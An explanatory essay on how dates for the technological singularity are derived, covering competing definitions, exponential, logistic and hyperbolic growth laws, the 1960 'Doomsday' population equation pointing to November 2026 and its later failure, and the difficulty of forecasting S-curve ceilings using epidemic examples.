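# Forecasting the Technological Singularity: How Dates Are Derived and How Nearness Is Judged

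## What is being forecast, and the three curves used to forecast it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast that existing models of the world no longer apply. Most accounts attribute this to artificial intelligence (AI), especially machines that can design better machines. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and science-fiction writers and futurists later popularised it. Forecasters have tried to date the event by fitting equations to world population, extending trends in computing power, polling experts and, more recently, measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

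Forecast dates for the singularity are hard to compare because they do not all refer to the same event. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine senses of the term, from accelerating change in general to the moment when growth starts to slow down. Four of these senses are enough to follow most forecasts.

### Four meanings of "singularity"

The oldest description of the singularity comes from an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and the changes in human life that came with it. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. It is uncertain how much of the wording is von Neumann's, because Ulam paraphrased the conversation,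 although he had quoted von Neumann directly one sentence earlier. Ulam also gave no date for the conversation. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the memoir's first draft as "written in haste".

Von Neumann did not refer to thinking machines in the remark, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took him to mean normal progress rather than superhuman intellect. If a singularity of that kind is approaching, technology as a whole should be advancing faster, and productivity across the economy is a natural measure of this. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), from the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, reports that US productivity growth instead slowed, from 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 to 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. This is evidence against an approach in von Neumann's sense up to 2019,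 but it does not show how AI systems built since then will affect the trend.

The statistician Irving John Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

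The argument is incomplete because a machine that designs better than people do will improve on itself once, but an explosion requires each improvement to make enough further improvement possible. If the gains shrink quickly from one generation to the next, the process fades out. Evidence for an intelligence explosion therefore has to come from AI development itself, specifically from how much of the design work machines do and whether each generation arrives sooner than the last. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. According to its analysis, the software feedback loop will probably be automated first and the chip production loop last. In that case, an explosion could be well under way before it had much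 effect on productivity figures.

Vinge defined the singularity by what people can know, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded". He expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created between 2005 and 2030 and to bring the singularity about. His 1993 essay is the fullest statement of this view but not the earliest. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage, which compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. In physics, such a singularity is a place where the known laws stop yielding predictions.

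Evidence for this is hard to identify. Vinge listed early symptoms, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner. He estimated that the time such ideas took to spread had fallen from decades to about eighteen months during his own working life, though he admitted that his imagination might be declining with age. The most direct sign would be good forecasts failing in many fields at once, but forecasts also fail because forecasters are bad at their work. Vinge also thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, so an absence of warning signs would not be strong evidence that it was far off.

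The fourth meaning is mathematical. A formula has a singularity where it stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Some growth formulas do this at a definite date, which can be found by fitting the formula to historical data. The evidence for such a date is how well the curve fits those data and whether new data stay on it. World population, the best-known case, stopped following its curve around 1970, as Sandberg notes. He found few people, if any, who expect a real quantity to become infinite. Physicists treat the infinities in the equations of gravity as marking the limits of the theory. Interpreted the same way, an infinity in a growth formula marks a date by which some factor outside the formula must have taken over. That factor might be a collapse, a levelling-off or a machine, and the formula does not show which.

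A date forecast for one of these events can't be used as a date for another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), showed that the stronger versions contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 assumes that the world after that arrival is predictable, which Vinge denied. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace when faster minds are doing the research, which is incompatible with Good's explosion. Sandberg concluded that long historical series of growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or an end of predictability. The sharpest conflict is with a definition that Sandberg traces to the Extropians, a futurist movement, and to the physicist Theodore Modis, in which the singularity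 is the point where acceleration turns into deceleration. A slowdown in productivity is evidence against von Neumann's singularity, but under this definition it could mean that the singularity has already passed.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Most methods of dating the singularity rest on a growth law, a rule for how fast a quantity grows given its current size. Nearly all of these methods use one of three laws. Below, x is the quantity, t is time and x₀ is the initial value of x.

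Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate r:

dx/dt = r·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

The doubling time D is also constant, at about 0.693/r. A quantity growing at 7 per cent a year doubles roughly every ten years, whatever its size. The curve eventually becomes steep, but its value is finite at every date, so no date is mathematically special.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

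dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K, the bracket falls towards zero and growth stops. Growth is fastest in absolute terms at the inflection point, where x is half the ceiling. Sandberg gives two reasons to expect ceilings or at least slowdowns. The universe may hold a finite number of useful facts, with the remaining ones harder to find. Geometry also limits physical resources, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that.

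In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to size:

dx/dt = x²/C, which gives x(t) = C/(T − t)

C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The quantity doubles whenever the time left until T halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the finite time before T.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth belong to one family, dx/dt = g·x^φ, where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly size feeds back on growth. Growth is exponential when φ = 1. When φ is greater than 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the hyperbola above. Growth can also be faster than exponential without x ever becoming infinite. Sandberg reports two examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec. If x grows at the rate x·(1 + log x), it stays finite at every date, but if the logarithm is squared,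 x reaches infinity at a finite date. Showing that growth is accelerating is therefore not enough to show that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table compares the three laws, with constants set so that each gives 100 in year 0 and 200 in year 10.

| Year | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic (infinite in year 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
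| 2 | 115 | 116 | 111 |
| 5 | 141 | 143 | 133 |
| 8 | 174 | 175 | 167 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 230 | 227 | 250 |
| 15 | 283 | 273 | 400 |
| 18 | 348 | 324 | 1,000 |
| 19 | 373 | 342 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 360 | no finite value |
| 30 | 800 | 559 | |
| 40 | 1,600 | 740 | |
| 60 | 6,400 | 935 | |

Over the first ten years the three series stay within 7 per cent of each other. The hyperbola then pulls away within a few years, but the exponential and the logistic are still within 4 per cent of each other in year 15, which is less than the error in many real measurements. The logistic series does not reach its inflection point until year 27. The time each doubling takes distinguishes the laws better than the levels do. Going from 200 to 400 again takes the exponential 10 years, while the logistic takes 12 and the hyperbola 5. Going from 400 to 800 takes the exponential 10 years, the logistic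 22 and the hyperbola 2.5. This comparison needs at least two full doublings, so a forecaster who has seen only one has to choose the law on other grounds.

### Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

An exponential curve has no special date of its own, so the forecaster has to add one by naming a level that stands for the event. Yudkowsky stated the premise: if technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, then people can predict fairly precisely when it will cross key thresholds such as the creation of AI. A threshold forecast of this kind consists of a quantity to track, a growth law and a threshold. If the quantity now stands at x, doubles every D years and has to reach the threshold θ (theta), then

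time left = D × log₂(θ/x)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the remaining growth factor. A quantity that doubles every two years and has to grow a thousandfold needs 9.97 doublings, which take about 20 years.

For distant thresholds, an error in the growth rate usually matters more than an error in the threshold. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, which at two years each delays the date by 6.6 years. The delay would be the same if the original gap had been a millionfold, because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold. An error in the growth rate stretches the whole interval in proportion. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, 20 years become 30, and 40 become 60.

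Taking a logarithm keeps moderate errors in the threshold from moving the date much, but some thresholds are uncertain by far more than a factor of ten. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where the participants disagreed about the computing power of the human brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of it. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in about 15 years and the second in about 50. Vinge added that matching the brain's hardware would probably not be enough, because the software would take many false starts and machines would need hardware well beyond the brain's before anyone got it to work. This raises the threshold further,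 by an amount nobody had measured.

Errors in the threshold matter more, relative to other errors, when the quantity is close to it. When only three doublings remain, the quantity has to grow eightfold, so a tenfold error in the threshold is larger than all the growth still forecast. If the true threshold is ten times lower than assumed, the quantity has already passed it. Forecasters who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether the event is years away or in the past.

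A logistic curve never reaches a threshold above its ceiling, however fast it is growing now, so it gives no date for that threshold. On a hyperbolic curve the choice of threshold hardly matters, so adopting the hyperbolic law more or less fixes the date. Starting from 100 in the table, the hyperbola reaches 1,000 after 18 years, 10,000 after 19.8 and a million just before year 20, while the exponential takes 33, 66 and 133 years.

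None of these formulas can show whether the quantity is the right one to forecast. Computing power may reach the level of a human brain on schedule without anyone knowing how to build a mind with it. Vinge himself said a singularity might fail this way, with very powerful hardware, performance curves that level off, and no runaway growth in intelligence.

### When, how near, and whether it has begun

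Some models of the singularity give a duration but no date. Sandberg describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine-learning theory. It counts from the day machines reach roughly human ability at solving problems. From then on, machines enlarge the community of computer scientists, and a larger community shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar. If that doubling time is initially four years, the formula reaches infinity after 4.6 years at one level of spending on AI, after 11 years at a tenth of that level and after 21.5 years at a hundredth. Converting any of these durations into a calendar date requires a separate forecast of the starting day.

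The nearness of the singularity can mean distance in level or distance in time. In year 18 of the table, the hyperbolic series stands at 1,000, which is no closer to infinity than 100 was, yet the date is two years away. Sandberg, drawing on Yudkowsky, gives another reason that impressions of nearness are unreliable. People notice differences in ability within the human range much more readily than differences far below it. A machine that improves at a steady pace would therefore seem to stand still for a long time and then quickly shoot past human level.

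Judging whether the singularity has begun requires a criterion for onset. For Good's explosion, the criterion must specify how much machines contribute to designing machines and how that contribution affects the pace of progress. Requiring only that machines help with design is too weak, because in 1993 Vinge had already pointed to automated design as an influence on progress in computing. The process could also begin and then stall, so knowing that it had begun would not settle the date. If the singularity is defined as the inflection point, it may have happened long ago. D. J. LePoire, whose work Sandberg summarises, fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and placed the midpoint at 1925, more than thirty years before Ulam's memoir appeared.

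## The 1960 population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

The best-known date derived from a hyperbolic curve comes from a study of world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a growth equation to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and von Foerster was a physicist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Their equation has no term for technology, but the argument behind it is that larger populations find better ways of living on the same planet. Later writers on the singularity took it as a model of how technology could speed up its own growth.

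### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Let N be the size of a population and α its growth rate per head, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. In the standard model, α falls steadily as N rises, so N follows an S-curve over time. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fit this curve reasonably well.

Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for organisms that compete because they cannot communicate well enough to do anything else. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions. In the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature, and each additional member may make that player stronger. α would then rise with N. As a tentative form they proposed

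α = a·N^(1/k)

where a and k are constants to be estimated from data. Since dN/dt is α times N, this gives

dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrating shows that N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date t₀. The population itself is therefore

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a)^k

and it becomes infinite at t₀, which the three called "doomsday". When k = 1 the curve is the simple hyperbola.

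To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, taken from encyclopaedias, almanacs, demographers' compilations and the statistics of the League of Nations and the United Nations (UN). They threw out estimates that seemed to be copies of one another. A note adds that the calculations left out the year 1958. The method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave these values:

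| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The equation also gives the time to the next doubling as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time left before 13 November 2026. The 1960 article prints this factor as 0.445, but with k = 0.99 it comes to 0.50, the same as for a simple hyperbola.

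### How seriously they meant it

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the fit had an error of five and a half years on either side, so it could not identify a year, let alone a day. The exact day was a joke. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In 2026 the date falls on a Friday.

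In another of the article's jokes, the three ran the formula backwards and found a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, which is far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. They admitted that the formula means little for periods when people could hardly communicate. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster "does not really believe" that humanity would breed itself to infinity, and that he used the equation to draw attention to a real problem. The article's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia.

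Von Foerster and colleagues were serious about two points. They thought technology had always kept pace with population and would do so for at least three more generations, so people would run out of room before they ran out of food. They also wanted governments to hold population constant, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. One measure they listed was taxing larger families.

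*Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) was among the first responses, a set of letters that *Science* printed that March with a reply. Critics objected that pregnancy takes nine months and that living populations rarely keep up even exponential growth for long. If half of all people bore a child every nine months and nobody died, population would grow by two-thirds of its size each year. The formula exceeds this limit set by pregnancy in mid-2025. It passes a realistic limit much sooner, because it requires the whole world to grow by 4 per cent a year from about 2002, and few countries have ever sustained that rate from births alone.

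Critics who expected population to reach a ceiling had also predicted poorly. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021) recounts that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others used S-curves to predict a series of maximum populations, and that the world's population kept growing past each one.

### Thirty years on schedule

The formula did well at first. A chronology in *Papers on World Population* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, who took part in the debate, lists the follow-ups in *Science*. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby published a letter in 1987 called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Both found that population was on or ahead of the curve. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, reported that population growth depends on the square of population, which is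 von Foerster's law with k = 1.

Population figures from the period support Serrin and Umpleby. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, Keyfitz (1977) described the world as just passing 4 billion people. In *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, Cohen (1992) gave the UN's figure of 5.3 billion for 1990. Moffett (1994) put the total at 5.6 billion, and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) put it at 5.8 billion. The table compares these figures with the formula's values and adds rounded UN estimates for 1960, 2000 and 2020, and the World Bank figure Yakovenko uses for 2023. The exponential column starts from the actual 1960 population and grows at 1.8 per cent a year, the average rate of the 1950s.

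| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Exponential at 1.8% (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1977 | 3.7 | 4.1 | just over 4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 9.3 | 8.1 |

The formula and the actual population diverged in the mid-1990s. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a 2010 conference abstract, Willms reports that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, although the published constants give a figure about equal to the actual population. After adding figures since 1960, Willms found that the data no longer supported the model. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

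The date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. That is weak evidence about anything, because no population could have become infinite and the curve had already been wrong for thirty years. New data stayed fairly close to the formula for more than three decades after publication, but this was not strong confirmation of an infinity in 2026, because a plain exponential, which never becomes infinite, fit at least as well over most of that period. World population less than doubled between 1960 and 1994, which was too little growth to tell the two laws apart.

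The evidence for acceleration before 1960 was better. On Discover's figures, population more than doubled in the 200 years from 1650 and more than doubled again in the next 100. It then doubled from 2.5 billion in about 37 years. So the acceleration could still have been real, and the hyperbola a good description of the centuries to which von Foerster and colleagues fitted it, despite the failure in 2026. That failure shows that a growth law can predict successfully for several decades while the important part of it remains untested. Successful predictions support an infinity only if a rival law without one would not have predicted the same data.

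### Reading the date from the growth rate

There is a quicker test than waiting for the totals to diverge. Differentiating the formula for N gives

dN/dt = k·N/(t₀ − t)

Dividing by N turns the left side into the growth rate r, so r = k/(t₀ − t), and therefore

t₀ − t = k/r

Because k is close to 1, the time left is about the reciprocal of the current growth rate. A population on such a curve that grows by 2 per cent a year has about 50 years left, and one that grows by 4 per cent has about 25. The rule needs only the current growth rate, but it assumes that the hyperbolic law is true.

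Keyfitz and Moffett each described what would happen if population kept growing at the rate of their day, so those rates can be worked out from their figures. In Keyfitz's example, 4 billion people would become about 15 billion by 2050, and in Moffett's, 5.6 billion would double by 2035. Population now grows by about 0.85 per cent a year.

| Year | Growth rate the formula requires | Actual growth rate | Time left by the rule | Implied date |
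|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 55 years | 2015 |
| 1977 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 55 years | 2032 |
| 1994 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 58 years | 2052 |
| 2026 | over 100% | 0.85% | 116 years | 2142 |

If population growth were truly hyperbolic, the implied date would stay fixed and the time remaining would shrink. Under exponential growth, the time remaining stays constant, so the date moves one year later every year, as it did between 1960 and 1977. When the growth rate falls, the date moves later by more than a year each year. In the 32 years since 1994, it has moved 90 years later.

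The growth rate also fell below the formula's prediction earlier than the total did. The rate was too low by 1977, while the total stayed above the curve for well over a decade after that. When Umpleby reported in 1987 that population was ahead of schedule, he was right about the total, but population was growing by less than 2 per cent a year and the formula by then predicted 2.5 per cent. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) places the change in the pattern of growth even earlier, around 1966. Moffett explained that the totals hid the change because poor countries had so many young people that their populations kept growing after the growth rate had dropped.

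### A refit with twelve thousand years of data

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, which for a hyperbola is a straight line that reaches zero on the date when N becomes infinite. From about 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line, which reaches zero in 2030. This supports a fit made 65 years earlier with a few dozen numbers.

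Yakovenko found a different pattern before 1700. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, taking some 2,800 years to increase by a factor of 2.7. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity only in the year 3130. Around 1693 growth became about four times faster, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Global population* (2024) also finds several breaks in the record, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire.

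These breaks undermine the 1960 article's claim that the date could have been predicted centuries earlier. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. That would mean population growth had followed a single law throughout. But on Yakovenko's estimates, someone who fitted the record up to 1700 would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries. His data and the shape of his early curve differ from theirs, so the comparison is not exact, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to those differences.

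The predicted date also depends on the exponent, k. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with infinities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and only had to change k, to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the model, suggests that 2100 also gives a reasonable fit if k is 1.17. The 1960 article's margin of five and a half years covers the scatter of the data around one assumed law, but not the possibility that the law is slightly different or stops applying.

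After 2000 the data points depart from Yakovenko's line, and 1/N stops falling towards zero. To describe this, he replaced the time left, t₀ − t, with the square root of (t₀ − t)² + 32². The added term makes almost no difference until the curve gets close to 2030, where it turns the infinity into a peak. He argues that hyperbolic growth has to break down when the time left becomes comparable to a human lifespan, since a population cannot keep changing much faster than its members live and die. The fitted curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He still gives 2030 in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, a web page last updated in February 2026.

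This forecast already looks doubtful. Near its peak, his curve allows growth of only about 0.4 per cent in 2026, roughly half the actual rate. At 0.85 per cent a year from his own figure of 8.062 billion in 2023, population would have passed his maximum around the end of 2025. The UN expects a peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko accepts that his date could be wrong by a decade or two, and argues that this would be tiny on the scale of human history. Such an error is small against twelve thousand years of growth, but allowing for it removes most of the precision of a forecast for 2030. *Footprints to singularity* (2021) used a similar model and predicted a peak of 7.2 to 7.6 billion between 2018 and 2023, but there were more than 8 billion people by the end of that period.

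### Did falling birth rates cancel the singularity?

The blogger Scott Alexander connected this history to the technological singularity in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay he labelled as very speculative. He describes a loop in which people make discoveries, discoveries allow the land to support more people, and the larger population makes discoveries faster. In the twentieth century families began to have fewer children than they could afford, so more wealth no longer produced more people. Machines did more of the work, but they did not make discoveries. Alexander thinks this broke the loop, and notes that the growth of world output stopped accelerating at about the same time. If money could buy artificial researchers, more wealth would again lead to more discoveries, and hyperbolic growth could resume.

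He is right about why population growth slowed. Birth rates fell while death rates were still falling too, so neither famine nor overcrowding was responsible. The year in his title is too early, since growth stayed above the rate the formula required until some time in the 1970s. Even with large families everywhere, the loop, at least in this form, could not have lasted past about 2002, when population would have reached its biological limit. Falling fertility ended it perhaps three decades earlier.

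It is much less certain that discoveries drove the loop. Yakovenko derives the hyperbolic law from two linked equations, in which population and a second quantity each grow faster as the other increases. He first describes this quantity as the achievements of civilisation, including knowledge and technology. For the period after 1700, he identifies it with the extra carbon dioxide in the air, a measure of fossil fuel use, because population rose almost linearly with carbon dioxide until 2000. The equations and the population curve are the same in either case. If cheap energy drove most of the growth, a new supply of researchers would not restart the process unless they also found a way round the limits on energy. The sudden acceleration around 1700 is also a problem for Alexander, because a loop that depended on population alone should have had no such jump. He argues that the Industrial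 Revolution did not break the trend in world output, but that is a different series from population.

Artificial researchers would remove one obstacle, because they can multiply without anyone having to bear and raise children. But if discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out, more researchers might only keep growth steady. Alexander expects that some other bottleneck would eventually appear. Evidence of whether AI speeds up growth would have to come from output or from research itself, since population figures do not include AI systems.

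## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve: forecasts of epidemic peaks

World population stayed close to its old curve for about two decades after its growth rate had turned down. It is similarly hard to tell whether any quantity that is still growing will level off, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Forecasters of the singularity who mistake an S-curve for an exponential may predict that a technology will cross thresholds it never reaches, while those who make the opposite mistake may wait for a levelling-off that does not come. Epidemics are useful for studying this problem because they grow and decline within months, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

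### Why the slowdown is hard to see

Dividing the logistic equation by the quantity x gives the current growth rate g:

g = r·(1 − x/K)

Here r is the growth rate at the very start and K is the ceiling. The growth rate has therefore fallen by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, a quantity that first grew at 20 per cent a year grows at 19 per cent. An observer would have to know both rates to well within one percentage point to notice the change. The level is no more informative, because a quantity that started from almost nothing is then only 5 per cent below its original exponential, a gap smaller than the typical error in the 1960 population fit.

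Rearranging the equation shows how this affects estimates of the ceiling:

K = x/(1 − g/r)

Suppose the observer can measure g/r to within 0.05. At 5 per cent of the ceiling the true ratio is 0.95, so the measured ratio could be anything from 0.90 to 1.00. A measurement of 0.90 implies a ceiling ten times the present level, and a measurement of 1.00 implies an infinite one. At half the ceiling, the same error gives an estimated ceiling between 1.8 and 2.2 times the present level.

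The time to the inflection point also has a simple formula. The ratio x/(K − x), which compares the growth already achieved with the growth still to come, rises exponentially at the rate r along the whole curve and equals 1 at the inflection point. If D is the initial doubling time, then

time to inflection = D × log₂((K − x)/x)

At 5 per cent of the ceiling, the remaining growth is 19 times the growth so far, so the time to the peak is log₂(19), or 4.2, initial doubling times. The table gives the time for other positions on the curve and for a ceiling ten times higher than the observer assumed.

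| Share of assumed ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | Time to inflection | Time to inflection if the ceiling is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 95% | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 4.2 |

Starting from 5 per cent of the lower ceiling, a tenfold higher ceiling delays the inflection by only 3.4 initial doubling times, or about ten days for an infection that doubles every three days. A tenfold higher threshold delays an exponential forecast by about as much. Two observers can therefore disagree tenfold about the final level and still roughly agree about the date of the inflection. For the same reason, a slowdown gives little warning of the inflection. When the growth rate has fallen by 20 per cent, which careful measurement might detect, the inflection is only two initial doubling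 times away.

### The Spanish epidemic of 2020

Over the course of an epidemic, the total number of cases follows an S-shaped curve, and the day with the most new cases is its inflection point. The number of active cases, meaning people infected at the same time, peaks somewhat later. In early 2020, many groups tried to forecast such peaks for COVID-19. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* that these peaks could not be forecast precisely.

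They extended the standard SIR model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die. In their version, susceptible people also enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, because they do essential work or break the rules. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others when nobody is confined, and λ the combined rate of recovery and death. While only a small part of the population is infected, active cases grow at the rate β·s − λ, where s is the share of people outside confinement. During a lockdown s falls from 1 towards p/(p + q), so the growth rate falls

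from β − λ to β·p/(p + q) − λ

If the second value is negative, cases peak and then decline. If it is positive, cases keep growing exponentially, but at a slower rate, until too few people are left to infect. The case curve bends either way, so a bend does not prove that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish records up to 29 March 2020, eighteen days after schools closed. They used a Bayesian method, which weights each combination of constants by how well it matches the data and some initial assumptions. The combinations that led to a peak carried only 26 per cent of the total weight. In the rest, the lockdown merely slowed the spread. The 95 per cent range of predictions ran from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially.

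A small calculation shows how such different futures can fit the same data. *Predictability* (2020), the preprint of the article by Castro and colleagues, lists the middle values of the fit as β = 0.425, λ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. With these constants, active cases keep growing and eventually double every 31 days. If p were 0.003, so that 0.3 per cent of confined people left confinement each day instead of 0.7 per cent, cases would peak about three months into the lockdown. The two versions would have differed by only 6 per cent on 29 March, but by 10 May the first would have had more than twice as many cases as the second.

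Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. The estimate of 26 per cent could still have been right, because events with that probability happen often. The government also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues think the closure may have been important. People react to an epidemic as it grows, and a curve fitted to past cases cannot account for their later decisions.

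The end of the epidemic remained uncertain even after the peak. Using data up to 9 May, Castro and colleagues found that active cases could fall below 1,000 at any time in a window of about three months centred on the end of October. Spain instead went through a long plateau and then a second wave, which *Predictive Mathematical Models of the Short-Term and Long-Term Growth* places between July and December 2020.

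Better records would not have removed the problem. Castro and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with their own equations, so that the data had no gaps or errors, and chose constants for which the lockdown failed. Fitting the equations to the growth phase still produced a wide range of possible outcomes, with a 3 per cent chance that the lockdown had worked. Perfect data from a known equation should in principle determine its constants, but the fit allowed for errors of unknown size, as a forecaster with real data must.

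Some forecasts from the same weeks were far more precise. *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* fitted a logistic curve to Spain's running total on 4 April and estimated that the final number of diagnosed cases would be about 154,000, with a 95 per cent range of 149,000 to 158,000. The curve accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variation in the data (R² = 0.9996). Spain's official count passed 200,000 before the end of April.

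The high R² was weak evidence because a running total almost always rises smoothly, and many curves can fit it closely. The narrow range came mainly from the choice of a logistic curve, which always levels off. Castro and colleagues point out in their preprint that logistic and similar curves cannot describe an epidemic that slows without stopping. Whether the epidemic will stop is the main question, and a forecaster who fits only such curves has assumed the answer before looking at the data.

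### How far off a fitted ceiling can be

Even when growth is logistic, the ceiling can be hard to estimate. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the error by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the noise and the part of the curve covered. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeats the rule but gives the confidence as 95 per cent. The rule applies only once growth has reached the inflection point, so it does not cover forecasts of when that point will come.

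The second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto reached its turning point on 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* estimated a final total of 223 cases from data up to 25 May, with a range of 200 to 247. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271. It settled at about 249 in early June, just above the first range. The analysis could identify the turning point only seven days after it had passed.

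Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who has criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil for treating S-curves as exponentials, warns that all fitting programs have this bias and that noise makes it worse. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later, which he considers bad luck because the error was within the range he expected. But his method depends on the forecaster's judgement, so two people with the same data may get different ceilings.

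Forecasts of solar power are the best-known case of expecting growth to level off too soon. For many years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying roughly level or rising slowly. Actual installations grew from less than 20 gigawatts in 2010 to well over 300 in 2023. Later editions started from the new, higher level and often showed growth flattening again.

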